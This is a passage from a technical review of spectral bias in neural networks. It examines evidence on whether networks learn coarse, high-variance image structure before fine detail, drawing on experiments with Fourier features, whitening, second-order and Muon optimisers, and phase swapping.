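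Smoothness is not the only thing that matters. Bias terms are constants added to each unit's input, and Basri and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards. Such a network can learn cos 4θ but not cos 3θ, although cos 3θ is the smoother function. (The exponents in the table for networks without bias terms refer to even frequencies.)

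For networks with smooth units, the bias can be even stronger. Xu and colleagues analysed a single hidden layer of tanh units, whose response is an S-shaped curve. The Fourier transform of tanh(wx) shrinks roughly as e^(−πk/(2|w|)), where k is the frequency in radians per unit of x. For w = 0.5, the amplitude at k = 4 is less than 1/500 of the amplitude at k = 2. So while the weights are small, the gradient comes almost entirely from the low frequencies.

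The arrangement of the inputs can also weaken the bias. Rahaman and colleagues bent the interval from 0 to 1 into a flower-shaped closed curve and trained networks to reproduce waves along it. The more petals the curve had, the more easily the networks learned high frequencies. Petals make the curve longer, which moves points with opposite targets further apart. For a wave with 200 cycles, a peak and the next trough are about 0.016 apart on a circle of radius 1, but up to 0.16 apart on a flower with 20 petals. How hard a wave is to learn depends on how much the output has to change per unit of distance between inputs.

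### What the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 measured

A classifier's function has one input for every pixel, so its full Fourier transform is far too large to compute. Xu and colleagues got round this by examining one direction in pixel space at a time. Xu (2018), in *Frequency Principle in Deep Learning with General Loss Functions*, describes the procedure for MNIST:

1. Find the first principal component of the training images and calculate each image's coordinate along it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
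2. Pick one class, and label each image 1 if it belongs to the class and 0 if it does not.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the labels as a function of the coordinate.
4. At intervals during training, do the same with the network's outputs, and compare the two at the frequencies where the labels have peaks.

*Frequency Principle* reports that a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 both matched the low frequencies of the labels first. The labels also had most of their strength at those frequencies.

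Xu and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on a single direction, in which they split the labels into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part at each image is a weighted average of the labels of all training images, with weight exp(−d²/2δ) for an image at distance d in pixel space. The relative error of the smooth part fell faster than that of the remainder at every width δ they report. This was also true of a 16-layer VGG network.

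These tests are weaker evidence than the sine-wave experiments that the network itself is biased toward low frequencies. The labels were already strongest at low frequencies, so a network that fitted the strongest parts first, whatever their frequency, could have produced the same result.

Frequency in these tests describes how the labels vary from image to image along the first principal component, and does not directly measure fine detail within an image. In photographs, that component is roughly overall brightness, the coarsest pattern possible. Suppose the share of ships rises steadily from 10 per cent among the darkest pictures to 20 per cent among the brightest. That trend is a low frequency in the test. If the share instead rose and fell ten times between dark and bright, it would be a high frequency, even though the pattern within the image would still be uniform brightness. The network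 receives whole images and may well use their edges, but each image enters the Fourier transform as a single number, so the result cannot show which details the network used.

The split into a smooth part and a remainder uses whole images only through the distances between them, so even a label that depends on a strong checkerboard pattern could belong to the smooth part.

Rahaman and colleagues' experiment on MNIST has the same limitation. They added a ripple, sin(k‖**x**‖), to the labels of two digit classes, where ‖**x**‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values. The network fitted slow ripples readily and fast ones only late in training. But ‖**x**‖ mostly reflects how much ink a digit contains, so fast ripples in the labels are unrelated to fine strokes in the images.

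The networks' bias toward smooth functions can be compared directly with the power spectrum of an image only if the image itself is the function that the network has to learn. In the 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues noted that the bias coincides with the decaying power of natural signals such as images and sounds. People often misread these results to mean that classifiers learn coarse image patterns first because of this match, and the remark makes that mistake easier.

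### When the function is a photograph

A coordinate network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Researchers train it on the pixels of one photograph until it can reproduce the picture. The output changes quickly with the input exactly where the picture changes quickly from place to place, so function frequency and spatial frequency are the same for this network.

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, described the training of such networks with the tangent kernel. If the output starts close to zero, the error in each component of the photograph is approximately

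c · e^(−κt).

The size c is the strength of the component in the photograph, so the photograph's spectrum determines how much the network has to learn at each frequency. The rate κ, which determines how fast the network learns the component, is an eigenvalue of the network's kernel. The kernel depends on the architecture and the positions of the pixels but not on their colours.

This numerical example assumes that the waves are eigenvectors, which is only roughly true here, and that κ = 1/f³, as for inputs on a sphere. The table gives the time until the error in a single wave falls to 0.01 for three kinds of picture. The first is a photograph with α = 2, whose amplitudes fall as 1/f.

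| Spatial frequency | Photograph, c = 1/f | White noise, c = 1 | Mostly fine detail, c = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 206 | 295 | 383 |
| 16 | 7,500 | 18,900 | 30,200 |

The network learns coarse waves first in all three pictures, as networks did in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with rising amplitudes. At f = 16, the amplitude in the picture with mostly fine detail is 256 times that in the photograph, but learning takes only four times as long because the time depends on the logarithm of c. A steep spectrum even shortens the time needed to learn fine detail, since there is less of it to learn.

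The same spectrum has a different effect when photographs are the inputs. In a linear classifier, the error along a component shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the variance of the photographs along that component, so the spectrum determines how fast each component is learned. Doubling the contrast of every picture doubles c in the coordinate network but leaves κ unchanged, so removing 99 per cent of the error takes as long as before. In the linear classifier, it quadruples every variance, so learning is four times as fast at the same learning rate.

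Coordinate networks are therefore poor evidence that natural spectra cause coarse-first learning. They learn a blurry version of a photograph first, but they would also learn the coarse waves of white noise first.

The target's spectrum still affects how accurate the reconstruction is when training stops. In *Spectral Energy Centroid*, Dadela, Kania and colleagues (2026) calculated the power-weighted mean spatial frequency of each of 100 photographs and trained coordinate networks of several designs and sizes on each photograph for 15,000 steps. Reconstructions were less accurate for photographs with higher mean frequencies, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.87. This follows from the formula if more of the picture is in components with low rates. Small networks may also be unable to represent fine texture, however long they train.

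### Fourier features as a remedy

If the network determines the rates, changing the network should change them. Tancik and colleagues left the photograph alone and replaced each pixel position **v** with a list of waves evaluated at that position:

γ(**v**) = [cos(2π**b**₁·**v**), sin(2π**b**₁·**v**), …, cos(2π**b**ₘ·**v**), sin(2π**b**ₘ·**v**)]

The random vectors **b** stay fixed during training. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same position, but a high-frequency wave can take very different values there. Like the petals of the flower, these Fourier features move neighbouring inputs apart, so correcting the output at one pixel has less effect on the next. They also make the kernel depend only on the displacement between two pixels, so its eigenvectors are waves. Drawing the vectors **b** from a wider distribution raises κ at high frequencies.

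Tancik and colleagues trained networks on a quarter of each picture's pixels and tested them on the rest. They measured quality in decibels, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Fourier features raised quality from 19.32 to 25.57 decibels for photographs, reducing squared error about 4-fold, and from 18.40 to 30.47 decibels for images of text, reducing it about 16-fold. Text probably gained more because letters have so many sharp edges.

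Tancik and colleagues showed that features with too much high-frequency amplitude make a network overfit. They trained networks on 32 points of a one-dimensional signal whose amplitudes fell as 1/f, using features whose amplitudes fell as 1/f^p. Lowering p strengthened the high frequencies and always reduced the training error, but the test error was smallest at p = 1, where the features' amplitudes fell at the same rate as the signal's. The target's spectrum is therefore a useful guide for choosing how fast a network learns each frequency, though it does not set those rates by itself.

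Choosing features by the target alone isn't enough. Dadela and colleagues found that larger networks generally do best with higher-frequency features, even on the same pictures. Training does not find good features on its own either. When Tancik and colleagues let gradient descent adjust the vectors **b**, the vectors hardly moved.

The preference for smooth functions is common, but designers can adjust it. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) reports that Fourier features and similar encodings are now standard in many coordinate networks, and describes alternatives such as sinusoidal units. Networks with ordinary units such as ReLU or tanh still recover fine detail slowly, as the review *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) notes. *Optimizing Rank for High-Fidelity Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) attributes the bias instead to the small number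 of directions that the weights and activations effectively use, and argues that both the optimiser and the architecture affect it.

### How the two causes combine in a classifier

A fully connected network has no built-in distinction between coarse and fine patterns. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change how well a network with random starting weights learns, although a smooth blob would then look like noise. A preference for smooth functions therefore can't make such a network favour coarse patterns unless something in the data connects the two.

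Variance can do this. Suppose that the label depends on the strength z of a single wave, which has variance λ. The output has to change from −1 to 1 as z goes from −√λ to √λ, as it does in the function sin(πz/(2√λ)). This function has a frequency of 1/(4√λ) cycles per unit of z. For images with λ = 1/f^α, that is

function frequency = f^(α/2) / 4.

With α = 2, the function frequency needed to use a wave is proportional to the wave's spatial frequency. A network that favours smooth functions will then also favour coarse patterns, but only because coarse patterns vary more from image to image.

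Karkada and colleagues' formula for kernel regression includes both causes as separate factors, with constants c_d that come from the kernel and variances that come from the images. Products of more components change direction more often, so a kernel whose constants fall quickly with d is strongly biased toward smooth functions.

The balance between the two can decide what a model learns first. In the 32-pixel example, the product of two waves at f = 1 has about 13 times the variance of a single wave at f = 16. For a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖**x** − **x**′‖²/2σ²), the ratio c₂/c₁ is 1/σ². If the total variance of the images is 1, the model learns the product first when σ² is below about 13 and the fine wave first when it is above. A wide enough kernel therefore makes the model learn a linear function of very faint detail before an interaction between two coarse patterns.

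Karkada and colleagues used the formula to predict learning curves, which show how test error falls as the number of training images grows. They needed only the covariance matrix of the images and an expansion of the labels in polynomials of the principal components. The predictions matched the learning curves of kernel regression on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the formula predicted the size of the error as well as the order of learning.

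Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, derived how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall when the data are Gaussian and their covariance follows a power law. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) explains that if the variances fall faster than 1/rank, the kernel's eigenvalues fall with the same exponent, apart from logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10, with its fitted exponent of 1.35, is in this regime, and an ideal photograph spectrum with α = 2 is on its border. When the exponents match, non-linearity changes which features the model learns at each stage, but not the overall rate at which learning slows down.

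*Spectral Reach* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for ReLU kernels, on the grounds that the eigenvalues of the non-linear terms fall faster than those of the linear term. That step looks wrong. The number of pairs of ranks whose product is at most m grows as m log m, so the sorted products of two variances fall slightly more slowly than the variances themselves. The exponent stays the same because the difference is only logarithmic.

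Learning times vary less in ordinary networks than in kernel regression. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single polynomial of the principal components, until the test error fell to 0.1. The training time was proportional to 1/√κ, where κ is the eigenvalue from the formula, whereas in kernel regression it would be proportional to 1/κ. With α = 2, a wave at f = 16 would take 16 times as long to learn as a wave at f = 1, instead of 256 times.

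In the theory of deep linear networks with very small starting weights, learning time also depends on a square root. If the label is the strength of one wave, rescaled to have variance 1, the best weight is b = 1/√λ. The mode strength is then s = λb = √λ, and learning time is proportional to 1/s = 1/√λ.

This account has two main limits. The formula assumes data close to Gaussian, and its accuracy declined from CIFAR to SVHN and again to MNIST, so it is less reliable for handwritten digits than for photographs. It also assumes a kernel that treats all directions in pixel space alike, which holds for fully connected networks but not for convolutional ones, whose small filters can shift the balance towards fine detail.

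Within those limits, the formula predicts that a model trained on whitened images would learn the finest wave as quickly as the coarsest, because all single waves would have the same eigenvalue, c₁ multiplied by the common variance. The bias towards smooth functions would remain if c₂ multiplied by that variance were less than c₁, because the model would then still learn single waves before products of waves.

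## Training on images whose spectrum has been changed

If the spectrum of the training images determines the order of learning, changing the spectrum should change the order. Experimenters can test this by altering the images while keeping the network the same. The test is difficult because changing the spectrum nearly always changes something else, and because there is no agreed way to measure which spatial frequencies a network is learning.

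### Reading an order from input gradients

Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, measured the order with input gradients. Instead of differentiating the loss with respect to the weights, as training does, they differentiated it with respect to the pixels of an image X. The result, ∂L/∂X, has one value per pixel and records how much the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. After every epoch (one pass through the training images), Lin and colleagues did the following:

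1. Compute ∂L/∂X for each test image.
2. Take its Fourier transform and reduce the power to one value for each ring of equal f.
3. Average over the test set and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

A high value means that small changes at that spatial frequency would strongly affect the loss. Lin and colleagues call this the network's learning priority. They proved that selecting one ring from the transformed gradient gives the same result as computing a separate gradient for that frequency band, so one calculation per image covers all the bands.

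For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the peak began at low frequencies, moved through the middle ones and reached the high ones after about 20 epochs. It stayed there for the remaining 180 or so. Test accuracy rose fastest in the first 15 epochs, while the peak was still moving. A ResNet-18 and a subset of ImageNet gave similar results.

### Adding high-frequency power to CIFAR-10

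Lin and colleagues then made two altered versions of CIFAR-10, using the same target spectrum for both, with a second peak at high frequencies. They trained convolution filters to bring the images' spectrum close to this target while changing the pixels as little as possible. Afterwards they restored the original low frequencies, so that only the fine detail differed. One version used the same filters for all images, while the other used different filters for each class, so that the added detail also revealed the class.

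During the first few epochs, the gradient spectra of the two networks developed similarly. Their averages over the first three epochs also resembled the spectra of the images. Lin and colleagues concluded that the spectrum of the dataset determines what a network learns early on.

After training, the networks differed greatly in how well they could use fine detail. The table shows their accuracy on high-pass images, which keep only the spatial frequencies above a cutoff radius r. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

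| Cutoff r | Class-specific filters | Shared filters | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.0% | 20.4% | 43.2% |
| 12 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 27.2% |
| 14 | 42.4% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| 16 | 30.4% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 18 | 30.9% | 10.0% | 8.3% |

Extra power alone evidently did not make fine detail useful. But each network was tested on images altered in the same way as its training images, so class-specific filters left a clue to the right answer in the test images. The 68.2 per cent result shows that the network could use this clue, not that it got better at using natural texture.

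The comparison between the other two columns is less reliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, a network trained on ordinary images scores 15.9 per cent at r = 12 instead of 27.2. That difference of 11.3 points is about as large as the gap between 27.2 and the shared-filter network's score, so the shared filters may not have reduced accuracy.

The early gradients count against the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for coarse patterns, whatever the data, because changing the fine detail would then not have changed those gradients. The experiment is less useful for choosing between overall variance and class differences as explanations. A shared filter that multiplies a wave by g in every image multiplies its variance by g² and the difference between the class averages by g, so both explanations predict that the network will use the wave sooner if g is greater than 1. The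 frequency principle predicts the same, because the images now lie further apart along that wave and a smoother function can separate them.

### Coarse structure from the wrong class

A third dataset left the spectrum almost unchanged but changed how the labels related to it. Lin and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of a second image from another class, and gave the result the second image's label. To a person, the combined image looks like the first one, so its label seems wrong.

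The input gradients still peaked at low frequencies early in training. They then moved to high frequencies much sooner than on ordinary images. By the end, the network had learned to ignore most of the coarse structure, as its accuracy on filtered versions of the ordinary test images shows:

| Cutoff r | Low-pass, ordinary training | Low-pass, recombined training | High-pass, ordinary training | High-pass, recombined training |
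|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 10% | 82% | 78% |
| 8 | 32% | 10% | 41% | 76% |
| 12 | 82% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| 16 | 91% | 40% | 11% | 11% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the early peak to the power of the low frequencies, which no longer indicated the class. This is their best evidence that overall variance is the cause, but the coarse structure still carried a little class information. Because the low frequencies always came from a different class, an image labelled "cat" never had the coarse structure of a cat. With ten equally common classes, the average coarse structure of the images labelled "cat" is the average of the other nine classes. Its difference from the overall average is −1/9 of what it was in the ordinary images.

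One-ninth of a large difference can still be larger than any difference in the fine detail. In the earlier example of off-centre objects, averaging left less than 1 per cent of a wave's amplitude at f = 8. A network that followed the class averages would therefore also have started with the low frequencies, but with the sign reversed.

Accuracy on ordinary low-pass images can distinguish the two accounts. A network that had learned the reversed averages would do worse than chance on these images, because the coarse structure of a cat would lower its score for "cat". The final accuracies are close to chance, which fits a network that ignores coarse structure. Lin and colleagues do not give the accuracies for the first few epochs, when the two accounts differ.

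### What an input gradient measures

The name "learning priority" suggests that the gradient peaks at whatever the network is learning at the time. In a linear model, it measures something else. For the output **w**·**x** and the loss ½(**w**·**x** − y)²,

∂L/∂**x** = (**w**·**x** − y) **w**.

The bracket is a single number for each image, so every image's gradient has the same spectrum as the weights. After rescaling, only the relative sizes of the weights remain. The result measures the network's current sensitivity to each wave, but not how fast that sensitivity is changing or how much it contributes to the predictions.

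The earlier example of two waves in linear regression shows how much this matters. A wave at f = 1 had variance 1 and best weight 1, and a wave at f = 8 had variance 1/64 and best weight 3. At t = 64, the weights were 1.00 and 1.90. The gradient then has 3.6 times as much power at f = 8 as at f = 1, so its peak has moved to the high frequency. But the model still relies mainly on the coarse wave, because the fine wave is so faint that it accounts for only about one-eighteenth as much of the variation in the model's output.

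The baseline's shift from low to high frequencies over the first 20 epochs could be partly of this kind. A linear model shifts this way when coarse waves settle first and fine waves need larger weights, so the result supports coarse-first learning. It does not show that the network spent the next 180 epochs learning fine detail.

In non-linear networks, the gradient passes back through the first layer, whose filters increasingly amplify fine detail as training continues, even with random labels. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* also notes that common architectures do about as well with fixed random filters in that layer as with learned ones. Part of the shift may therefore come from a change in the filters that matters little for classification.

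The averaging is also a problem because images with large errors have large gradients, so the images that the network still gets wrong increasingly dominate the test-set average. If those images differ from the rest, their growing weight can move the peak. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 also hides whether sensitivity at low frequencies has fallen or has only been overtaken by sensitivity at higher frequencies. Lin and colleagues compared the gradient and image spectra by eye and did not measure how well they match.

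The measure is more reliable for comparing networks of the same design at the same early epoch, which is how it is used with the altered datasets, than for tracking what one network learns over time. Hacohen and Weinshall's method of filtering the test images during training is more direct.

### A class with a band to itself

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, reached a different conclusion from artificial images. They divided the frequencies of a 32-by-32 image into four bands of equal width, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four datasets, each with its own special band. They built every image from at least eight randomly chosen waves, favouring low frequencies as in photographs. The four classes differed in the bands that the waves could come from:

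| Class | Bands used | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | all except the special band | yes |
| C1 | all except the special band | no |
| C2 | all four | no |
| C3 | only the special band | no |

The fixed pattern in class C0 was a set of eight diagonal waves spread over the whole spectrum. Wang and colleagues removed these waves from the other classes.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and calculated the F1 score of every class during the first 500 steps. The F1 score is high only if a network finds most members of a class and rarely assigns other images to it. C3 had the highest score at the start in all four datasets, whether its band was the lowest or the highest, and C0 had the second highest. In their *Supplementary material*, they report the same early lead for C3 with AlexNet, VGG-16 and a smaller ResNet. They concluded that networks first learn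 the most distinctive frequencies, which can be low or high.

The results show clearly that the first class a network recognises can be one made only of fine detail. It is less clear whether the network used the fine detail to recognise it, because when the special band is B4, C3 is also the only class with no coarse structure. A network that responded only to coarse waves could therefore identify C3 by their absence. Ruling this out would require removing B4 from the test images early in training and checking whether the network still recognised C3. Wang and colleagues never removed the special band in the band-removal tests they describe.

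The design made the fine detail both distinctive and much stronger than it usually is. When B4 is the special band, the sampling rule puts about 28 per cent of the dataset's power there, mostly because of C3. This assumes that all waves are equally strong, the frequencies run up to 16 and the classes are equal in size. In photographs with α = 2, B4 would hold about 10 per cent of the power.

Wang and colleagues also studied a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Zebra images have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird images have less power than the other classes at nearly all frequencies. Networks seemed to learn both classes early. For hummingbirds, however, the evidence is high recall on filtered images, which means the networks correctly labeled most of the hummingbirds. Filtering removes power from every image, so a network that associated low power with hummingbirds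 might give that label to many filtered images, whatever they showed, and still have high recall. Wang and colleagues caution against directly using their measure of class differences in the spectrum to predict which class a network learns first.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Lin and colleagues' explanation suggests that a network first uses image structure with high power, then keeps what is distinctive. The results with recombined images fit this well, since the network began by using strong but misleading coarse structure and later stopped using it.

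Distinctiveness cannot be only a late influence. With batches of 100 images, an epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps, so Wang and colleagues' networks had singled out the distinctive class within the equivalent of one epoch, whereas Lin and colleagues averaged their early gradients over three.

Linear theory offers a simpler way to reconcile these results. A weight that starts at zero initially grows in proportion to q = λb, the covariance between the wave and the label, where λ is the wave's power and b is its best weight. So q is zero for a strong wave unrelated to the label, and small for a faint wave even if it predicts the label perfectly. In Wang and colleagues' images, the special band was both powerful and distinctive. In the recombined images, the low frequencies had very high power and a weak, reversed relation to the labels, which could be enough for their weights to grow fastest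 at first. As training continues, the weights depend less on q and more on b, so a misleading wave loses its influence.

This account fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tests it properly. A proper test would need images in which strong coarse patterns are independent of the label and faint fine patterns predict it, and it would need to vary the strength of each separately.

Hacohen and Weinshall came closer by keeping the images fixed and changing the labels. They relabelled images of two classes so that a linear classifier could separate them perfectly using only the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components. Non-linear convolutional networks learned the labels faster when they depended on fewer, stronger components. This was true whether the new labels resembled the original ones or were based on randomly shuffled labels, so the real content of the classes made little difference.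 The relabelling could not show what a network does with strong but irrelevant components.

### Whitening the images

Whitening gives all principal components the same variance, which removes any learning order that variance alone produces. ZCA whitening, the usual method for images, rescales each component without rotating the data. The images remain recognisable but look like faint drawings of edges, because whitening strengthens fine detail relative to coarse structure.

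Hacohen and Weinshall found that, as predicted, the weights of five-layer linear networks approached their best values at the same pace along all components after whitening. Linear networks normally learn real labels faster than shuffled ones, because real labels depend more on the strong components. With whitened images, they learned both at the same rate.

Hacohen and Weinshall measured how consistently convolutional networks learned images in the same order. They trained two groups of ten VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, scored how early each group learned each image, and correlated the two sets of scores. Whitening the images lowered the correlation only moderately over all images, but by half among the 20 per cent learned fastest. In linear networks trained on images of cats and dogs, the correlation collapsed after whitening. Variance thus seems to explain much of the shared order at the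 start of training and less later.

The surviving correlation is evidence that VGG networks learned the images in a shared order, but not that they still learned coarse structure (low frequencies) first.

They might have done so all the same, because whitening does not remove the relation between components and labels. Dividing a component by its standard deviation √λ changes its covariance with the label from λb to √λ·b. Take the two waves from the earlier example again, with variances of 1 and 1/64 and best weights of 1 and 3:

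| | Ordinary images | Whitened images |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of variances, coarse to fine | 64 | 1 |
| Ratio of covariances with the label | 21 | 2.7 |

After whitening, a wide linear network with ordinary starting weights would learn both waves at the same speed, instead of learning the coarse wave 64 times as fast. In a network with very small starting weights, learning time depends on the covariance, so whitening would reduce the coarse wave's advantage from a factor of roughly 21 to 2.7, and the coarse wave would still come first. The class-difference explanation therefore predicts that whitening weakens the order but does not remove it. This result is weaker evidence against the spectrum than it first appears, because the spectrum contributed to the original covariances.

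The frequency principle could also produce an order on whitened images, and Hacohen and Weinshall tested one version of it on ordinary images. In this version, an image whose nearest neighbours mostly belong to other classes should need a rapidly changing function, so networks should learn it late. When they measured distances between raw pixels, the correlation between learning speed and the share of neighbours in the same class was 0.46 for a small dataset of mammals but only 0.01 for a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The correlations were much higher when they used distances in the networks' last hidden layer. But the networks had already learned to place similar images close together in that layer, so these higher correlations are weak evidence of what caused the order.

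Whitening can also remove information that a network uses to learn. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) proved that a network with a fully connected first layer and random starting weights that favour no direction can use the training images only through their pairwise products, **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ, which measure how similar the images are. If the training set has no more images than each image has pixel values, whitening makes the image vectors equally long and perpendicular to each other, so the training set no longer contains any information about which images resemble each other.

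In their experiments, fully connected networks trained on whitened CIFAR-10 images reached a given training accuracy in up to 100 times fewer epochs, but their test accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower, even with the largest training set. Wide residual networks also did worse on whitened images. A change in learning order after whitening could therefore occur because the problem is much harder, since whitening makes faint noise as prominent as the outline of an object.

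### Optimisers that equalise directions

Changing the optimiser avoids altering the images. Newton's method, the classic second-order optimiser, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. In linear regression that matrix is the covariance matrix Σ, so the distance to the best weights changes by

**v** ← **v** − ηΣ⁻¹Σ**v** = (1 − η)**v**.

A linear model trained with a second-order method learns every component of the images at the same speed. Wadia and colleagues showed that its predictions are identical to those of gradient descent on whitened images, and that the equivalence extends to very wide networks. Second-order training leaves the images unchanged, so it shows more clearly than whitening that linear models learn coarse structure first because gradient descent learns high-variance components faster.

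Practical second-order methods only partly equalise the learning speeds. They blend the matrix with a fraction ρ of the identity, so a component of variance λ is learned at the rate λ/((1 − ρ)λ + ρ). With ρ = 0.01, a wave at f = 16 in the 32-pixel example takes 3.6 times as long to learn as a wave at f = 1, instead of 256 times. In Wadia and colleagues' tests on a small convolutional network, the unblended method gave a higher test loss than gradient descent, but some blends gave a lower one.

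Muon, which takes equal steps in every direction, also comes close to equalising learning speeds. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analysed an idealised version in a linear model. Starting from zero, each weight grows as ηt until it reaches its best value and then stops. The time this takes is proportional to the best weight and does not depend on the variance. For the waves at f = 1 and f = 8 with best weights of 1 and 3, the fine wave takes 3 times as long instead of 64. An equalising optimiser can therefore still finish learning coarse structure first, although all the weights start growing together.

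Vasudeva and colleagues tested Muon on coloured MNIST digits in which colour predicted the label for 99 per cent of the training images. Colour dominated the strongest principal components, and the digits' shapes were in weaker ones. Accuracy on digits with the "wrong" colour rose much earlier with Muon than with two optimisers that normalise the gradient without equalising its directions. The network evidently began using the weaker components sooner, as the variance explanation predicts.

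Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment on MNIST digits with an extra bright pixel also bears on power and distinctiveness. The pixel predicted the label perfectly at every brightness, so changing the brightness changed its power but not its reliability. They tested the trained networks on images whose pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent more often followed the handwritten digit, whereas the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel. The data were the same, so the optimiser must have caused the difference. However, brightness also scales the difference between class averages, so this experiment too cannot separate the effect of overall variance from that of class differences.

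*From Parallel to Sequential* explains how noise from small batches restores the learning order under Muon. Without noise, Muon takes equal steps for gradients of 0.1 and 0.2, because it keeps only the sign of the gradient in each direction. With random noise of standard deviation 1, the sign is often wrong, and the average step is about 0.08 for the weaker gradient and 0.16 for the stronger one. The stronger direction therefore moves twice as fast again, as it would without Muon. Anyone who uses Muon to remove the learning order should report the batch size.

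Results from larger networks are consistent with the general picture but do not test it. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet. Networks trained with Muon spread information more evenly over many directions in their hidden layers than those trained with Adam, and were more robust to corrupted images. However, these directions need not correspond to spatial frequencies.

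The optimiser most relevant to this question is Muon-C (Qing and Li, 2026), which acts on spatial frequencies directly. It takes the Fourier transform of each convolution kernel's update and equalises the update separately at each frequency. A 3-by-3 kernel has only nine frequencies, so the division is coarse. Qing and Li trained networks to generate CIFAR-10 images and measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better. After 40,000 steps, the distance was 9.9 with Muon-C, 22.3 with ordinary Muon and 51.3 with Adam, a widely used optimiser. After full training with tuned settings, the distances were 3.4, 3.5 and 3.8. Muon-C's advantage was therefore large early in training and small at the end, as one would expect if unequal learning speeds were the main obstacle. But Qing and Li measured the quality of whole images, so the gain could also come from faster learning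 at all frequencies.

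## Pairwise correlations before edges: what the power spectrum leaves out

Whitening changes the strength of the waves that make up an image but not their phases, or positions. For images whose statistics are the same at every position, the power spectrum determines the correlation between every pair of pixels and contains no other information. Edges and shapes depend on how the phases line up. A theory based on the spectrum can therefore explain at most what a network learns from these correlations.

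### Two sets of images with the same spectrum

Take two sets of 32-by-32 images. In the first, every pixel is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second, every pixel is 0 except one at a random position, which is +32 or −32.

Each pixel in the second set is non-zero in one image out of 1,024, where its squared brightness is 1,024, so its variance is also 1. Two different pixels are never non-zero together, so their covariance is zero, as in the noise. The two sets have the same mean, covariance matrix and flat power spectrum, although they are easy to tell apart by eye.

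The two sets first differ in the averages of products of four pixel values. The average fourth power of a pixel's brightness is 3 in the noise and 1,024 in the second set. In terms of waves, the sets differ in their phases. The waves in a one-pixel image all peak together at the bright pixel (or all dip together, if it is dark) and cancel everywhere else, while the waves in the noise have unrelated phases. The waves in an edge are also aligned, since they all pass from dark to light at the same place.

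The mean is a first-order statistic, and the covariance is a second-order, or pairwise, statistic. Averages of products of three or more pixel values are higher-order statistics. The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so Gaussian noise can stand in for images with only pairwise structure.

### Exchanging the phases of two pictures

The bird and snake hybrids described earlier, which looked like whichever picture supplied the phases, follow a classic demonstration by Oppenheim and Lim (1981).

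Part of the reason is that photographs have similar amplitudes, so the exchange changes the amplitudes much less than the phases. But edges also survive larger changes to the amplitudes. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* kept the phases of natural images and drew every amplitude at random, which made the average spectrum flat, and the edges largely remained. *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision* shows that giving all the waves equal amplitude works like an edge-enhancing filter.

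Highly repetitive patterns are an exception. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms* reports that the structure of a perfectly regular pattern follows the amplitudes. Such a pattern has nearly all its power in a few waves, so which waves are strong almost determines what it looks like.

Trained networks do not always agree with people about hybrids. In an example from *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021), an image combined the phases of a revolver with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. A convolutional network classified it as a jigsaw puzzle, while people still recognised the revolver. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) swapped phases in the pictures and inside trained networks. Only about 14 per cent of predictions matched the picture that supplied the phases after a swap in the pictures, but up to 72 per cent did after a swap in a hidden layer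 of GFNet, a network that filters its features in the Fourier domain.

The low figure for pictures does not prove that the networks relied on amplitude, because the hybrids are noisy and unlike anything in the training set. These experiments also tested networks only after training, so they cannot show which kind of information the networks learned first.

### From class averages to higher-order statistics

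Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the order directly. They began with a single neuron that learns to separate two classes. Write **m** for the difference between the class averages and S for the covariance within the classes. During training, the neuron's weights point in three directions in turn:

1. along **m**, which depends only on the averages;
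2. along S⁻¹**m**, which also takes the covariance into account;
3. along a corrected direction that depends on products of four inputs.

The first two stages resemble linear regression, where the weights start to grow along the label covariances **q** and end at Σ⁻¹**q**. Only the third stage depends on statistics beyond pairwise correlations. The neuron's decision boundary is a straight line in all three stages, so the neuron comes to use more complicated statistics without computing a more complicated kind of function. This differs from the frequency principle, which concerns the function the network computes.

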